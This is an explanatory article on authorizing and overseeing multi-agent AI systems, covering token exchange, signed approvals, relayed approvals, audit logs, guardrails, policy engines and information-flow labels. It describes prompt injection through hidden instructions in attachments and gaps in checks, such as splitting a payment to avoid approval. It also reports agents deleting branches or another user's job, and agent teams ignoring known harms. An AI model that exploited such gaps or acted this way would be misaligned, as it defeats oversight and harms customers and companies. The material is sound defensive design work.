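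Neither token identifies the manager. The customer can authorize the billing agent to request a refund but not to spend the company's money. The manager isn't acting on the customer's behalf. So the payment software needs evidence of the manager's approval in addition to the token.

Billing's token lists triage as an earlier actor, but *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that RFC 8693 treats earlier actors as information only. The payment software is supposed to decide whether to accept a request from the token's main claims and the current actor. If the company discovered that an attacker had controlled triage all afternoon, it would have to go beyond the standard to reject every payment request that had passed through triage.

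### Narrowing permission at each hop

Security engineers generally advise giving each program in a chain no more rights than the previous one. If Sₙ is the set of rights in the nth token, P(aₙ) is everything the company lets agent aₙ do, and Rₙ is what the agent asks for, then the rule is

Sₙ = Sₙ₋₁ ∩ P(aₙ) ∩ Rₙ

where ∩ means "only the rights that appear in both". This suits an orchestrator and a subagent. If billing can read orders and create refunds, and asks a subagent to look up a payment, the subagent requests only `orders:read` and can't pay anyone.

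It doesn't suit the transfer from triage to billing. Triage deliberately lacks `refunds:create`, so under this rule billing could never get it. The company could give triage the right just so that it can pass it on, but then triage could create refunds, which is what the company wanted to prevent. The alternative is for the server to calculate each token from G, the rights the customer granted at login:

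Sₙ = G ∩ P(aₙ) ∩ Rₙ

If G contains both rights, triage gets `orders:read` and billing gets `refunds:create`, as in the table. The disadvantage is that an agent with few rights can now bring in one with more. If a thief deceives triage, the case still reaches an agent that can issue refunds, so billing's own limits have to be strict enough without relying on triage. RFC 8693 leaves the choice of formula to the server's policy.

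### Expiry and revocation

Short lifetimes limit the damage from a stolen token, but exchanging tokens can undo this. If the server gives each new token a full five minutes, a chain of six tokens can keep a permission valid for half an hour. The server can prevent this by never letting a new token expire later than the one it replaces.

Revocation has a similar gap, because an exchange doesn't create a lasting link between the old token and the new one. Suppose the real customer calls at 16:08 to report a stolen phone, and the company cancels the login. Billing's token still works until 16:11, unless the server keeps track of which tokens came from which login and the payment software checks the token with the server before paying. OAuth has standards for cancelling a token (RFC 7009) and for checking whether one is still valid (RFC 7662). The check adds one request per payment, which is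 little overhead when $4,800 is at stake.

The refund also has to wait overnight for the call-back, but billing's token lasts only five minutes. By the time billing resumes, triage's token has expired too, so billing has no valid token to exchange for a new one. The authorization server can store the customer's original grant, check in the morning that nobody has withdrawn it, and issue a new short-lived token. This is better than issuing a token that lasts until morning, which a thief could use all night.

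This takes some care even inside one company. If billing renews a live token by exchanging it, the new token may list billing twice, as both the current actor and an earlier one. RFC 8693 doesn't specify whether the server should keep the duplicate. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, for the OpenID Foundation, October 2025) lists problems still to solve, including lasting permission for work that continues without the user, agents that delegate to further agents, and agents that act for several people at once.

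### Standards, drafts and products

Token exchange is a finished standard, but most of the newer work on agent identity isn't. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF. A draft lapses after six months unless its authors renew it, and it has no official standing unless a working group adopts it. Even then, it becomes a standard only if the IETF approves it as one.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) has got furthest among drafts specifically about agents. People from AWS, Okta and OpenAI helped write it. It describes how to apply OAuth and an existing architecture for giving running programs their own identities, and proposes no new protocol. The IETF's working group on that architecture adopted the draft, and by September 2026 draft-ietf-wimse-aims had replaced it. The last version under the old name was intended to be informational, meaning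 advice rather than a standard.

The individual drafts suggest that the existing standards leave gaps. Prasad and colleagues, who work at Oracle, JPMorgan Chase and two other companies, argue that OAuth lacks common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating a chain of actors. They define six profiles, which differ in whether the chain is "declared" or "verified" and in how much of it the receiver sees. McGuinness (2026) argues in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that the existing specifications give no consistent way to describe an actor across different kinds of token, or to mark whether an actor is an agent. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) combines several OAuth extensions so that evidence of the user's consent accompanies a request over several hops.

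These gaps hardly matter for a refund inside one company, where the same server issues every token and can apply its own rules. They matter much more when an agent hands work to another company's agent, because the second company has to rely on a chain that someone else's server recorded.

The American standards agency NIST is at an earlier stage. In February it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). In it, NIST outlines a proposed project and asks how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The centre behind the paper builds reference designs from commercially available technology, so the project will probably produce a worked example that companies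 can copy. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for co-author Galluzzo's November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). Industry has also produced guidance, such as the Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026).

| Work | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange (RFC 8693) | IETF standard since 2020 |
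| Kasselman and colleagues | Adopted by a working group and replaced by its draft |
| Prasad and colleagues | Individual draft, due to expire on 17 December |
| McGuinness | Individual draft, first version due to expire on 1 November |
| Xue | Individual draft from July |
| South and colleagues | White paper |
| Booth and colleagues | Draft concept paper for a proposed project |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Industry guidance, version 1.0 |
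| Google's Agent Payments Protocol | Open specification, published in 2025 |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity | Products |

A company can buy a product today but should ask which of these documents the product follows, because two products may record the same chain differently.

### Signed payment mandates

A token shows what an agent may do, but not whether a person agreed to a particular payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025 with more than 60 partner companies, addresses this for purchases. It uses mandates, meaning digitally signed statements of what someone agreed to. The original design has three:

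- An intent mandate sets conditions in advance, for a purchase the agent will make while the user is away. For example, the user might allow two concert tickets for up to $200 in total.
- A cart mandate covers the exact items and price, and the user signs it after seeing them.
- A payment mandate tells the bank and the card network that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

A digital signature is a code that software calculates from a text and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the text has changed. Agents can therefore pass a signed mandate along the chain without anyone having to trust them to repeat it correctly. An agent can still leave the mandate out of a summary, but then the payment fails, which is much better than making a payment that nobody approved.

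AP2 is for buying things, so it doesn't fit a refund directly, but the company could use the same method for the manager's approval. The approval system would sign a statement with the manager's identity, the order number, the amount of $4,800, an expiry time and an identifier. The payment software would compare the statement with the call and pay only if they match. It would also have to record the identifiers it has accepted, because otherwise a retry after a dropped connection could pay the customer twice on one approval.

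If the signed statement doesn't mention the bank account, the signature is equally valid for a payment to the old account, the new one or a thief's. The employee who makes the call-back should therefore produce a separate statement about the account.

A signature can't show that the manager read the request, that the screen displayed it accurately, or that the manager was the one using the account. The question of who is using the account comes up again when a paused run resumes.

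### When an agent relays an approval

Without a signed statement, the recipient of an approval usually gets just a sentence saying that someone approved. Suppose triage's note to billing includes "the manager said yes". This may well be true, but it is only triage's report of an approval, because billing has nothing from the manager.

The sentence could have come about in several ways. The manager may have approved this refund. The manager may have approved $480, or a different order. The customer may have written "your manager already agreed to this", and triage may have shortened it. A summary may have turned "waiting for the manager" into "approved by the manager", an error like those Woolford and Suzuki cite. Billing reads the same words in each case, so it can't tell which one happened by reading more carefully or by getting a more confident note.

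Billing can use the report as a reason to check the approval system. If it finds a valid approval for this order and amount, it can treat the condition as cleared. Otherwise, the condition is still open, even if it was reported as cleared. A policy engine, which is separate software that tests actions against rules, can make the same check without relying on the model.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, gives some support for this treatment. It names three "principals" whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, the operator (usually a company that builds a product on Claude) and the user. Principals are defined by their role in the conversation, so another AI can be one. When one copy of Claude directs subagents, it acts as their operator or user, and it treats anything they send back as information,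 not instructions. If a subagent reports "the manager approved this, pay now", the directing Claude should consider the report but isn't bound to obey it.

Approvals passed down from an orchestrator to a subagent are harder to handle. When the orchestrator says "the manager approved this," the subagent is hearing it from a principal whose instructions it would normally follow. But having subagents doesn't give an orchestrator a manager's authority. Similarly, the constitution lets operators expand what users may do only up to the operator's own level of permission.

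It also addresses messages in the user's part of the conversation that are supposedly from the operator or Anthropic. Claude should be wary of giving unverified messages more than a user's level of trust, but it can be less wary when they ask for more caution. The same approach makes sense for the refund. If triage reports that the manager said no, billing can stop without checking, because a false no would only delay the refund, while a false yes could cost $4,800.

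These roles fit a transfer less well, because the triage agent is no longer involved and its note is just part of the history that the billing agent receives. Under the January 2026 text, Claude should use discernment when roles are unclear, and Anthropic expects to provide more guidance for systems with several models.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. OpenAI announced a new version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the previous version and found the chain of command, which ranks instructions by their source, essentially unchanged. A new note says that the model should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. For example, a billing agent that is not allowed to pay before the call-back should not ask a subagent to pay either.

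Both documents describe what a company wants its models to do, and a model can fall short of that. They give good reason to expect a recent model to question a relayed approval, but the payment software should still require the original approval.

### The audit record

After a payment goes wrong, an investigator has to establish who asked for it, who decided and who acted. The entries for the refund might look like this:

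| Time | Written by | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March, 16:02 | Authorization server | Token t-301: customer 7731, actor triage |
| 10 March, 16:06 | Program running the agents | Triage transfers the case to billing |
| 10 March, 16:40 | Approval system | Manager 204 approves $4,800 for order 5512 (approval A-91) |
| 11 March, 09:12 | Call-back system | Employee 37 confirms the account ending 0418, using the old phone number (call C-12) |
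| 11 March, 09:30 | Authorization server | Token t-402: customer 7731, actor billing, earlier actor triage |
| 11 March, 09:31 | Payment software | $4,800 paid to the account ending 0418, using t-402, A-91 and C-12 |

The investigator starts with the last entry and follows its three identifiers. The token leads to the customer who asked and the agent that acted, the approval to the manager who decided on the amount, and the call to the employee who confirmed the account. If A-91 were missing, the investigator could tell without reading any conversation that the payment software had paid without an approval.

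Each system writes its own log entry. If the billing agent wrote the whole log, the line "manager approved" would be another relayed approval, but would look more convincing than the note it came from.

Some questions can only be answered if the entries are more detailed. The approval entry should include what the manager saw, because approving a misleading request is a different mistake from approving a request without reading it. Each agent's entry should give the model, its instructions and the handoff record it received. The payment entry should give the version of the rules in force. The systems should also record refused attempts, since five rejected payments before a successful one would suggest that an agent was looking for a way round the rules.

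A trace identifier connects log entries from different systems. Under the W3C's Trace Context standard, each request carries a header with a 32-character identifier for the whole job and a 16-character identifier for the step that sent the request. The receiver keeps the job identifier, creates a new identifier for its own step and records the sender's step as the parent. An investigator can then rebuild the job as a tree, including work that ran in parallel.

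A trace identifier works well as long as one request leads directly to the next. After an overnight wait, the new session starts a new trace unless the program saved the old identifier. OpenAI's Agents SDK lets a developer link several traces with a common group identifier. Another company's system may replace the identifier or drop it. An investigator can use the identifier to find the relevant entries, but needs the signed token to prove who sent the request, because any sender can write any value in the header.

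### Tracing a failure to one agent

A complete log doesn't always show which agent caused a failure, particularly when every action was permitted but somebody misunderstood the case. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could identify the responsible agent from the conversation. They collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and had people mark that agent and the step where it made the decisive mistake.

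Under the paper's definition, a mistake is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. The best method for finding the agent responsible was right 53.5 percent of the time, and the best result for finding the exact step was 14.2 percent. These were models from 2025, and newer ones probably do better, but a company shouldn't discipline a supplier or rewrite an agent based on such a judgement alone.

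The definition is also better for finding where a failure began than for deciding what to fix first. Suppose triage wrongly writes that the manager said yes, billing doesn't check, and the payment software doesn't require an approval. Correcting any one of the three would have stopped the payment, so triage is at fault under the rule about the earliest mistake. But the company would do better to fix the payment software first, because a check there also stops the next false approval, whichever agent writes it.

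## Checking policy at each transition

A check in the payment software is the last chance to stop a bad refund. A company can also run policy checks earlier, automatically testing a message or action against its rules before it goes ahead. These checks can catch problems that don't show in the payment call, such as a condition dropped from a handoff note.

### Where a check can sit

OpenAI calls its automatic checks "guardrails". OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes three kinds for the Agents SDK, and they leave part of the refund's route uncovered:

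| Point | What a check could catch in the refund | What the SDK offers |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | The customer asks about someone else's order | Input guardrail, for the first agent only |
| Handoff message | Triage's note omits the call-back | No guardrail, but developers can add their own code |
| Tool call | The payment would go to an unconfirmed account | Tool guardrail, on tools that have one |
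| Returned result | A looked-up document contains hidden instructions | Tool guardrail, on tools that have one |
| Final answer | The reply reveals another customer's details | Output guardrail, for the last agent only |

Suppose a developer gives the billing agent an input guardrail that rejects payments to a new account before the call-back. The customer writes to triage, so triage is the first agent in the chain and billing's guardrail never runs. The developer may not notice, because the guardrail works in any test that starts with billing.

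An output guardrail on the billing agent would run, since billing writes the final reply, but the refund may already have been paid by then, in which case the guardrail could only block the message "we have paid your refund".

By default, OpenAI runs an input guardrail at the same time as the model and its tool calls, so that the customer doesn't have to wait for it. A fast agent could therefore call a tool before the guardrail has finished. Developers can make the agent wait for the guardrail, and OpenAI recommends this when starting it sooner would be too costly or risky.

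For workflows with several agents, OpenAI advises putting validation next to the tool that has the side effect. For the refund, this means putting a tool guardrail on the payment tool, so that the check runs no matter which agent calls the tool. Checking the handoff note needs custom code. The function that the SDK runs at a transfer could compare the note with the policy system and raise an error if the note omits an open blocker.

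### Rules enforced by code

A policy engine keeps the rules outside both the agent and its tools. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service from AWS for running agents, has had one in general release since March, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). It sits in a gateway between the agents and their tools:

1. The billing agent's model requests the refund tool and supplies an order number, an amount and an account.
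2. The program running the agent sends this call to the gateway with an access token.
3. The engine tests the call against every policy that applies to it.
4. If any "forbid" policy matches, the answer is no. Otherwise, one matching "permit" policy is enough for a yes. If nothing matches, the answer is no.
5. The gateway forwards the call to the payment software or refuses it.

The policies are in Cedar, an open-source language for such rules. The refund rule could look like this:

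```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments__create_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<company gateway>"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("payable_account") &&
  principal.getTag("payable_account") == context.input.account &&
  (context.input.amount <= 1000 ||
   (principal.hasTag("approved_order") &&
    principal.getTag("approved_order") == context.input.order))
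};
```

The first three lines inside the brackets specify who is asking, which tool they want and which gateway it is behind. The values after `context.input` come from the model's call. The tags come from the access token, so the model can't change them. In this design, the authorization server sets the tags. It puts the customer's old account in `payable_account` until an employee has confirmed the new one, and it adds `approved_order` when it finds the manager's approval.

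By the evening of 10 March, the manager has approved the refund, but nobody has made the call-back. The model submits a request to pay the new account. The token still contains the old account, so the policy doesn't match and the gateway rejects the request. The next morning, after the call, a new token contains the new account and the same request goes through.

Any such policy should distinguish tags from inputs, because the model supplies the inputs. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example that forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date. The order date is an input, so a model that supplies the wrong date can get a refund for an older order. The tool should look up the date itself rather than take it from the model.

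The refund policy also has gaps. It checks that the manager approved this order but not how much the manager approved, so a call for $48,000 on the same order would pass. The tags in AWS's examples hold text, which is awkward to compare with a numeric amount. The payment software still has to compare the amount with the signed approval. Cedar also has no stateful operations, so a policy can't add up earlier payments. Unless something else keeps a running total, an agent could pay the $4,800 as five refunds of $960 without any approval.

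These restrictions let software analyse the rules mathematically. AWS's tools detect a "forbid" that cancels out a "permit", and a policy that can never match, such as one that requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum". They can also show whether an edit makes a policy more permissive, which is easy to misjudge. In AWS's example, adding a condition to an exception looks stricter, but the new policy allows an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old one blocked.

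None of this shows that a policy does what the company meant. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a limit of "$500 or less" but gives code that requires the amount to be under 500, so a refund of exactly $500 fails. The code is valid and consistent, and only someone who knows the intended rule would spot the error.

The engine covers only calls that go through the gateway, so it can't stop a payment that the billing agent makes with its own login.

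### Rules judged by a model

Some rules depend on what the user meant, which tags don't record. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent started deleting branches on the remote server. The user might have meant only the copies on their own machine.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a separate model, called a classifier, that judges such actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the results because they may contain hostile instructions.

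This arrangement can fail when the agent delegates, because a subagent receives its task where a user's message would normally be. Suppose a user asks why a build is slow, and the orchestrator tells a subagent to delete the old files on a shared server. A classifier that monitors only the subagent will mistake the orchestrator's instruction for a user's request and treat the deletion as authorised.

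Claude Code therefore runs the classifier at both ends of a delegation. When the orchestrator delegates the task, the classifier still has access to the real user's messages, so it can detect that the orchestrator added the deletion. It can then deny the delegation before the subagent acts.

Before a subagent's results go back, the classifier also reviews everything the subagent did. This check is for cases where a subagent with a harmless task reads a web page containing a prompt injection, which is text written to take control of an agent. If something looks wrong, Claude Code puts a security warning in front of the results but still delivers them.

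Anthropic doesn't explain why this check only warns, but the choice makes sense. The subagent's actions have already happened, so withholding the report wouldn't undo them, and the orchestrator may need the report to repair the damage. If the check blocked reports, a false alarm would also discard the whole subtask's work. If the orchestrator acts on a poisoned report, its own risky tool calls still have to pass the classifier. However, the orchestrator is also a model and may ignore the warning.

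Neither check replaces a rule in code, because the classifier can make mistakes that a fixed comparison can't.

### Choosing between code and judgement

Code alone can check a policy when the rule is exact and every fact it needs comes from a system the agent can't write to. Both of the refund's blockers meet these conditions.

Judgement is unavoidable when a rule depends on meaning. A model or a person has to decide whether the two $4,800 charges are for the same purchase or the customer ordered twice, whether triage's note fairly represents what the customer asked for, and whether the person who answered the call-back sounded like the customer. A developer's code can only require that each question be answered.

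Code can often at least tell when judgement is needed. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes policies with three possible outcomes: allow, deny or ask a person. For the refund, a policy could deny payment to an unconfirmed account and ask a person about an account that changed six months ago.

When a company checks actions with both code and a model's judgement, it is safest to let the model block an action that the code would allow, but never allow one that the code would block. A mistaken or deceived model can then do no worse than delay a valid refund or fail to add protection beyond the code's. The drawback is that somebody has to update the code when a legitimate case doesn't fit the rules.

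### Labels that travel with data

A policy engine usually tests the values in a call without information about what influenced them. Suppose the customer attaches a bank letter with hidden instructions for the agent to look up another customer's account and email the details to a stranger. The email call may still have the right form and a valid token.

Information-flow control deals with this by attaching labels to data. Software gives each piece of data a label when it arrives, carries the label over to anything made from that data, and checks the labels before each tool call. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied the idea to agents in a system called FIDES. It uses two kinds of label:

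- **Integrity** is either trusted or untrusted. Anything that draws on untrusted data is untrusted, so an agent that has read the letter can't take a consequential action without approval.
- **Confidentiality** can be a list of people who may read the data. If z draws on x and y, then readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

In Microsoft's example, an agent answers email for a user called Alex. It reads a message about sales figures that only Alex and Priya may see, and another from Marco. Anything it writes afterwards has the readers

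{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

and the system won't send it to Marco without asking. This works even if the model never notices that the figures are confidential.

The labels depend on what is in the agent's context, so one untrusted email can restrict the rest of the job. FIDES reduces this problem by storing untrusted text in a variable and giving the main model the variable's name. The main model can pass that name to a tool, or ask a second model, which has no tools, to extract something from the text. If the main model has to read the text itself, it can open the variable, but its context then becomes untrusted.

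### What labels cost in completed tasks

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) builds on FIDES with an agent called Prudentia, which takes the labels and policies into account when it plans. Prudentia has to justify opening a variable before it opens it. It can also ask the user to endorse, or vouch for, the contents so that its context stays trusted. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. But the user then has to read the whole email carefully, because a hidden instruction in it would also become trusted.

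The team tested four agents on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. The basic agent has no labels and needs approval for every consequential action. The others need approval only when a call fails a label check. With GPT-5, the results were:

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals used in completed tasks |
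|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic with labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

If nobody is available to approve actions, Prudentia's task completion rate is 7.3 points lower than it could be, but it still completes about as many tasks as the basic agent does with a person approving every step. Earlier evaluations reported losses of up to 30 percent from this kind of defence, but Kolluri and colleagues point out that those evaluations compared a labelled agent that couldn't ask anyone for approval with an unprotected agent that didn't need it.

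Prudentia's results depend heavily on the model. With the older GPT-4o, it completed only 61.4 percent of tasks even with unlimited approvals, compared with 72.2 percent for the basic agent. Models that reason before answering handle Prudentia's added complexity better. On the banking tasks, GPT-4o also cost far more to run with Prudentia, at about 3.9 cents per task compared with 0.4 cents for the basic agent with labels, although the team hadn't yet tried to reduce this.

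The approval counts come from runs without attacks, and the team assumed that a person would approve every call in a successful run. The guarantee holds only if the labels and policies are right, and it doesn't cover ordinary mistakes, such as refunding the wrong one of two orders. It also assumes that the user is honest, which a company can't assume about a customer requesting a $4,800 refund. If the company labelled every customer message as untrusted, every refund would need approval. Labels are therefore more useful for attachments and web pages than for the refund request.

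### Labels across a handoff

A label helps the next agent only if the handoff preserves it. CaMeL, an earlier system, tracks each value's source within a single agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that giving each agent its own copy of CaMeL isn't enough, because one agent can write a value from a tool into its instruction to another. The receiver then treats that value as part of a trusted instruction, much as a Claude Code subagent assumes its task is what the user wants.

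The proposed fix sends the instruction and the data through separate channels. The instruction must not depend on any tool result, and the data must have its history attached. If billing asked a subagent to examine the customer's bank letter, "find the account number" would go in the instruction channel and the letter in the data channel. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys other methods, including SafeFlow, which carries risk labels through a graph of tasks, messages, tool events and agent states.

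Labels that survive every handoff also accumulate. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of agents without a language model. Some tool calls introduced sensitive data, and any agent that handled such data stayed "sensitive" from then on. They measured loss as the share of tool calls that introduced sensitive data or ran in a sensitive state, since a policy might block those calls.

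In tasks with 20 tool calls, four of them sensitive, routing all messages through a central orchestrator raised this share by about 5 percentage points compared with direct links. The orchestrator picks up the label of everything it passes on. Direct links between all agents avoid this, but a team of 5 then has 10 links to monitor, and a team of 20 has 190.

Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents reduced the loss in every layout, which is another reason to keep payment data with billing and away from triage. But no layout eliminated the loss, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a way to lower labels safely. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes two such exceptions: declassification, which permits a specific release of sensitive data, and endorsement. Someone must decide when each exception applies, so labels can reduce the number of judgements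 but not remove the need for them.

Microsoft's Agent Framework already offers labels as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that a tool without a label counts as trusted and public. If a developer forgets to label the tool that reads attachments, the framework treats the bank letter as trusted text.

### When nobody checks the whole

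Each of these checks covers one message, call or piece of data. A team of agents can pass all of them and still produce a bad result, because no agent tests whether the parts work together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens and what prevents it. The study compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The manager split the job into eight parts, one per programmer, and the programmers couldn't message each other.

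One job was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a condition that is fatal in the test if missed. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The two goals were deliberately incompatible. With 28 cases among 100 test patients, reaching 95 percent means treating at least 27 people, which costs

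(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

per patient on average. The agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice, and the teams sacrificed more patients. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent with Mythos Preview, 36 points lower with Opus 4.7 and 35 points lower with Opus 4.6. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1, the gaps were only about 1 and 5 points.

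Another model read the transcripts to find out why. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data and less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they discovered this, they were less likely to try to fix it. Some said another agent should deal with it, some argued it didn't need fixing, and others said nothing. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility.

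Across the five models, the single agent's catch rate was 24.1 points higher than the team's. Adjusting for whether any agent tested the whole system reduced the gap to 18.4 points. Also adjusting for whether any agent found the harm reduced the gap to 16.8 points, and adding whether any agent tried to fix the harm reduced it to 3.9. Together, the three behaviours account for 84 percent of the gap, and most of the reduction came from the last adjustment. The researchers observed these behaviours but didn't assign them, so this is an association.

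### Remedies for diffused responsibility

The researchers also tried changes to the team. A "safety lead" was one of the eight programmers, with responsibility for the safety of the whole system and the right to change any file. A "safety document" was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing the work and shared with everyone. The second job in the table was a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation while attracting views. The figures are gains in the safety score over the plain team, in percentage points:

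| Arrangement | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

Using the lead and the document together was the most reliable remedy. The lead alone did very well on sepsis, but its gain on the recommender could be due to chance, and so could the group chat's gain on sepsis. The document seems to work differently from the lead. It probably made each programmer a little more cautious, but it didn't make agents test more or find more problems.

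None of the review arrangements reliably closed the gap. The team tried separate reviewers for each programmer, programmers reviewing each other, and the manager reviewing everyone, each with ordinary instructions and again with safety instructions. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the system's safety, or telling them to report concerns to the manager, didn't reliably close the gap either. A company that adds a reviewer at every handoff may therefore get much less protection than it expects.

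Diffusion of responsibility explains the recommender results less well. The same three behaviours accounted for only 16 percent of that gap, and even this could be due to chance. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on sepsis but the smallest on the recommender, at 3 points, so a team's performance on one task is a poor guide to its performance on another. In a third test, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. Adding an independent ethics lead raised the ethics scores of teams running on Opus 4.1 above the single agent's, and adding the document helped further. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so teams built on other models may behave differently.

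Staying within an assigned task is often right, and a well-run system enforces it through permissions. The safety lead's permission to change any file goes against the usual advice to give each agent as few permissions as possible. The refund doesn't require such broad access. The company could make billing responsible for the whole refund, from the customer's identity to the account that receives the money, and let it stop a payment at any stage.

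## Deciding which steps need a person

Even if billing is responsible for the whole refund, people should make some of the decisions in it. But a manager who had to approve every order lookup would soon approve everything without reading it, so the company has to decide in advance which steps are worth interrupting someone for.

### The criteria in use

Nearly every list of criteria for deciding which steps need a person includes reversibility. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that use agents, recommends human approval before irreversible actions such as permanent deletion, sending messages and making payments. A change can also be hard to undo because of its consequences, such as a contract or a sale.

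The next factor is usually how much harm a mistake could do. Dayos, an automation company whose case IMDA describes, scored every type of internal IT ticket on three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60 percent of tickets, such as password resets, go through without an engineer. For another 30 percent, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent doesn't handle the last 10 percent, which include security changes and updates to live systems.

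Dayos counts a password reset as fully reversible. The password can be reset again, but if a thief gets into the account, whatever they read or order before someone notices can't be fully reversed. A reviewer audits a sample of the automatic tickets every two weeks, which is much longer than a thief needs.

Money is convenient as a criterion because code can compare an amount with a limit. A rough estimate can help to set the limit. Let p be the chance that a payment is wrong, d the chance that a reviewer would notice, L the loss that the company couldn't recover, and c the cost of a review. A review pays for itself when

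p · d · L > c

Suppose a review costs $5 and catches half of all wrong payments. Reviewing a $4,800 refund is then worthwhile if more than about 0.2 percent of such refunds are wrong. The threshold is 1 percent for a $1,000 refund and 50 percent for a $20 refund. It depends on the reviewer as well as the amount. If the reviewer catches only one wrong payment in twenty, each threshold is ten times higher, and no error rate could justify reviewing a $20 refund.

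Some companies also have a person check anything an agent sends to other people. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three of Anthropic's customers for *Running auto mode in production*. At Garner Health, a manager set Claude Code not to approve its own emails and Slack messages. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, lets Claude Code write code unattended but checks its comments on colleagues' code before they go out.

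It is harder to write a rule for when an agent should check what the user meant, because an agent that has misunderstood a request often has no sign that anything is wrong. In one incident at Anthropic, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone else. Unusual behaviour is easier to detect. For example, ordinary code can flag a delivery route twice as long as the median, a case IMDA describes.

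The last criterion is legal duty, which can require a person even when the other criteria don't.

### Plans, single actions, classes and finished work

Once a company knows that a person should be involved, it still has to choose what that person approves:

| What the person approves | Where it works well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The whole plan | Jobs where a wrong direction wastes the most work | Facts that the agent learns later |
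| Each action | A few serious actions | Errors in the requests a tired reviewer waves through |
| A class of actions for a limited time | Many similar actions | An unusual case that fits the description |
| The finished work | Jobs where nothing takes effect before the review | Harm done along the way |

Approving a plan takes little effort, and the person can correct the plan instead of only accepting or refusing it. People also seem to take plans more seriously than requests for single actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39 percent of the plans they see but only 3 percent of requests for single actions. Part of the difference may be that a plan contains more to disagree with. For the refund, a manager could approve the plan "pay the customer back once we have confirmed the account", but that approval wouldn't cover any particular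 account number.

Approvals that cover a whole class of actions need careful limits. In Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's cases, permission to edit files ends with the session, while permission to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) can last for the whole project. CodeBuddy can still ask again if a previously approved command looks suspicious, for example when the agent attaches a second command that writes a file.

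Users tend to make standing permissions too broad. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written one for shell commands. Some of these users allowed every command. Many more allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent.

Reviewing the finished work interrupts people least. One of Nuro's agents worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left three pull requests, or proposed code changes, for an engineer to read in the morning. This is sensible for code because a pull request changes nothing in the main version until someone accepts it. If an agent had already sent a payment, a reviewer who rejected it would have to try to get the money back.

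### Routing in Claude Code

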